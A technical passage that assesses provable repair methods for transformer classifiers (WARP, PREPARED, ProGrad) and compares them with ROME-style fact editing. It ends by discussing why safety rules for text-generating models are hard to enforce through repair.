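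The experiments do not show that the dense layer's extra weights helped. By default, WARP restricts each round's change to a matrix of rank two. Its formula then gives 2 × 768 = 1,536 unknowns, only twice the number of useful weights in the output layer. (Hsu and colleagues report 3,072 unknowns, which is the size of the LoRA correction.) Raising the rank to 32 increased the time for DistilBERT on SST-2 from 33 to 989 seconds without improving accuracy on unseen attacks. The main comparison also omits repair of the output layer, the alternative that WARP is meant to improve on.

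### Does the guarantee cover a neighbourhood?

WARP's guarantee extends to a small ball around each corrected sentence's vector v. If L is the product of the largest factors by which W and W_c can stretch a vector, the answer stays the same for any change to v no longer than

ε = gap / (2L).

The gap is a difference between two scores, so it can change at a rate of up to √2 L. The 2 in the denominator is enough to account for this because it exceeds √2.

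The ball surrounds the input to the repair layer and does not correspond to any simple set of sentences. A change to a single word passes through all the attention layers before it reaches the repair layer, and can move v much further than ε. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the unseen attacks lay a median of 37 radii from the nearest corrected sentence, and only five of the 1,207 were within 20 radii. The repaired network classified all five correctly, but its accuracy on attacks beyond 50 radii was 46.8%.

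Hsu and colleagues consider the radius very conservative because random changes to v first altered the answer at a median size of 25 times the radius for DistilBERT and 250 or 400 times for BERT. But random changes are a weak test in 768 dimensions. A random change typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any particular direction, including the most harmful one, so a much smaller change could alter the answer if its direction were chosen deliberately.

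### How large a transformer can a repair reach?

Region repair is possible in some models with attention. Tao and Thakur used PREPARED on a 12-layer BERT classifier for film reviews, editing only its last layers. The region was a box around each input sentence's numerical representation. At a half-width of 0.0001, the verifier could handle only 66 of the sentences, and before repair it could prove the right answer throughout the box for 60 of them. PREPARED extended this to all 66 in 981 seconds and lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 83.5%. With boxes five times as wide, the verifier could handle only 26 sentences. PREPARED succeeded on all of them, and accuracy fell to 82.4%.

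Tao and Thakur applied point repair to larger models, using ProGrad on two language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, with lists of 100 and 200 sentences. ProGrad constrains how much each word contributes to the answer, as measured by the model's gradients. In these tests, the constraints required the contributions to stay close to those in a larger model. ProGrad met every constraint in 9 to 32 minutes, while two fine-tuning methods met at most 67%. Accuracy fell by about one point in one of the four runs and rose in the others. The constraints apply to the explanation of an answer, so they do not guarantee the answer itself.

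| Method | Largest transformer | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| ProGrad | Qwen3-1.7B, about 1.7 billion weights | Word contributions at listed sentences |
| PRoViT | ViT-L/32, about 300 million | Answers for listed images |
| WARP | BERT, about 110 million | Answers for listed sentences and a small ball around each one's features |
| PREPARED | A 12-layer BERT classifier | Answers within a tiny box around each sentence |
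| Certified edits by Uddin and colleagues | Two layers, 64 values per token | Two skills on small regions |

The frozen part adds little computation to point repair, but a region guarantee requires bounds on every output the frozen part could produce, and these bounds become looser with each attention layer. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proof techniques are hard to scale to modern transformers, which keeps related work on small models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) likewise aims to prove narrow claims about small parts of a network, such as whether a part always makes the same decision as a simple reference program. It explicitly does not aim to verify whole language models.

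### Editing facts with ROME

Researchers who edit facts in language models also change single layers. ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for the activations that determine the model's answer about a subject and makes a rank-one change to the weights of one layer. In its simplest form, such a change replaces W with

W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k),

where k is the layer's input when the model reads about the subject and v* is the output that should produce the new fact. The edited layer then returns exactly v* for k. For another input k′, its output shifts by (v* − Wk) times (k · k′)/(k · k), so the edit also affects any input that resembles k.

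This resembles WARP, which makes a rank-two change in each round. But WARP imposes inequalities on the final scores and checks them before it stops, whereas ROME's formula sets only the output of the edited layer. The later layers determine the model's answer, so a developer has to test whether the model states the new fact, even when the question is reworded, and whether other facts have changed. According to Nawas and colleagues, ROME can update only one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads thousands of edits over several layers, but both methods need each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Neither enforces a predicate on a region, or even on a list of inputs.

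### What a predicate for open-ended text would need

Hsu and colleagues suggest adapting WARP to models that generate text, but note that the gap may need a new definition. A language model writes one token at a time by scoring every token in its vocabulary, so a rule about a single step can be linear. Suppose a bank's assistant must never write a 16-digit card number, and each digit is a separate token. After 15 digits in a row, it is enough for the full stop to score higher than all ten digits. If the system instead samples tokens using the standard softmax formula, a lead of 14 over every digit keeps the chance of a sixteenth digit below 1 in 100,000.

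Point repair could enforce this for a list of conversations, but the rule has to hold after every text that ends in 15 digits. There are too many of these texts to list, and a small box around one does not contain the others. A region that matched the rule would have to contain texts with very different wording. Each token also becomes part of the next input, so enforcing a rule about a whole answer raises the same problem as preventing a crash that results from a controller's earlier actions.

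For card numbers, a filter outside the network that blocks the sixteenth digit is simpler than repair. Repair would be more useful for rules about meaning, such as not helping with fraud, but these are much harder to write as a formula. Tao and Thakur give safety properties for chatbots as an example of this difficulty, and point to work on simpler substitute rules and on learning rules from data. If the rule is a trained classifier, repair can guarantee only that the classifier labels the answers acceptable, and some of those answers may be harmful ones that it misclassifies.
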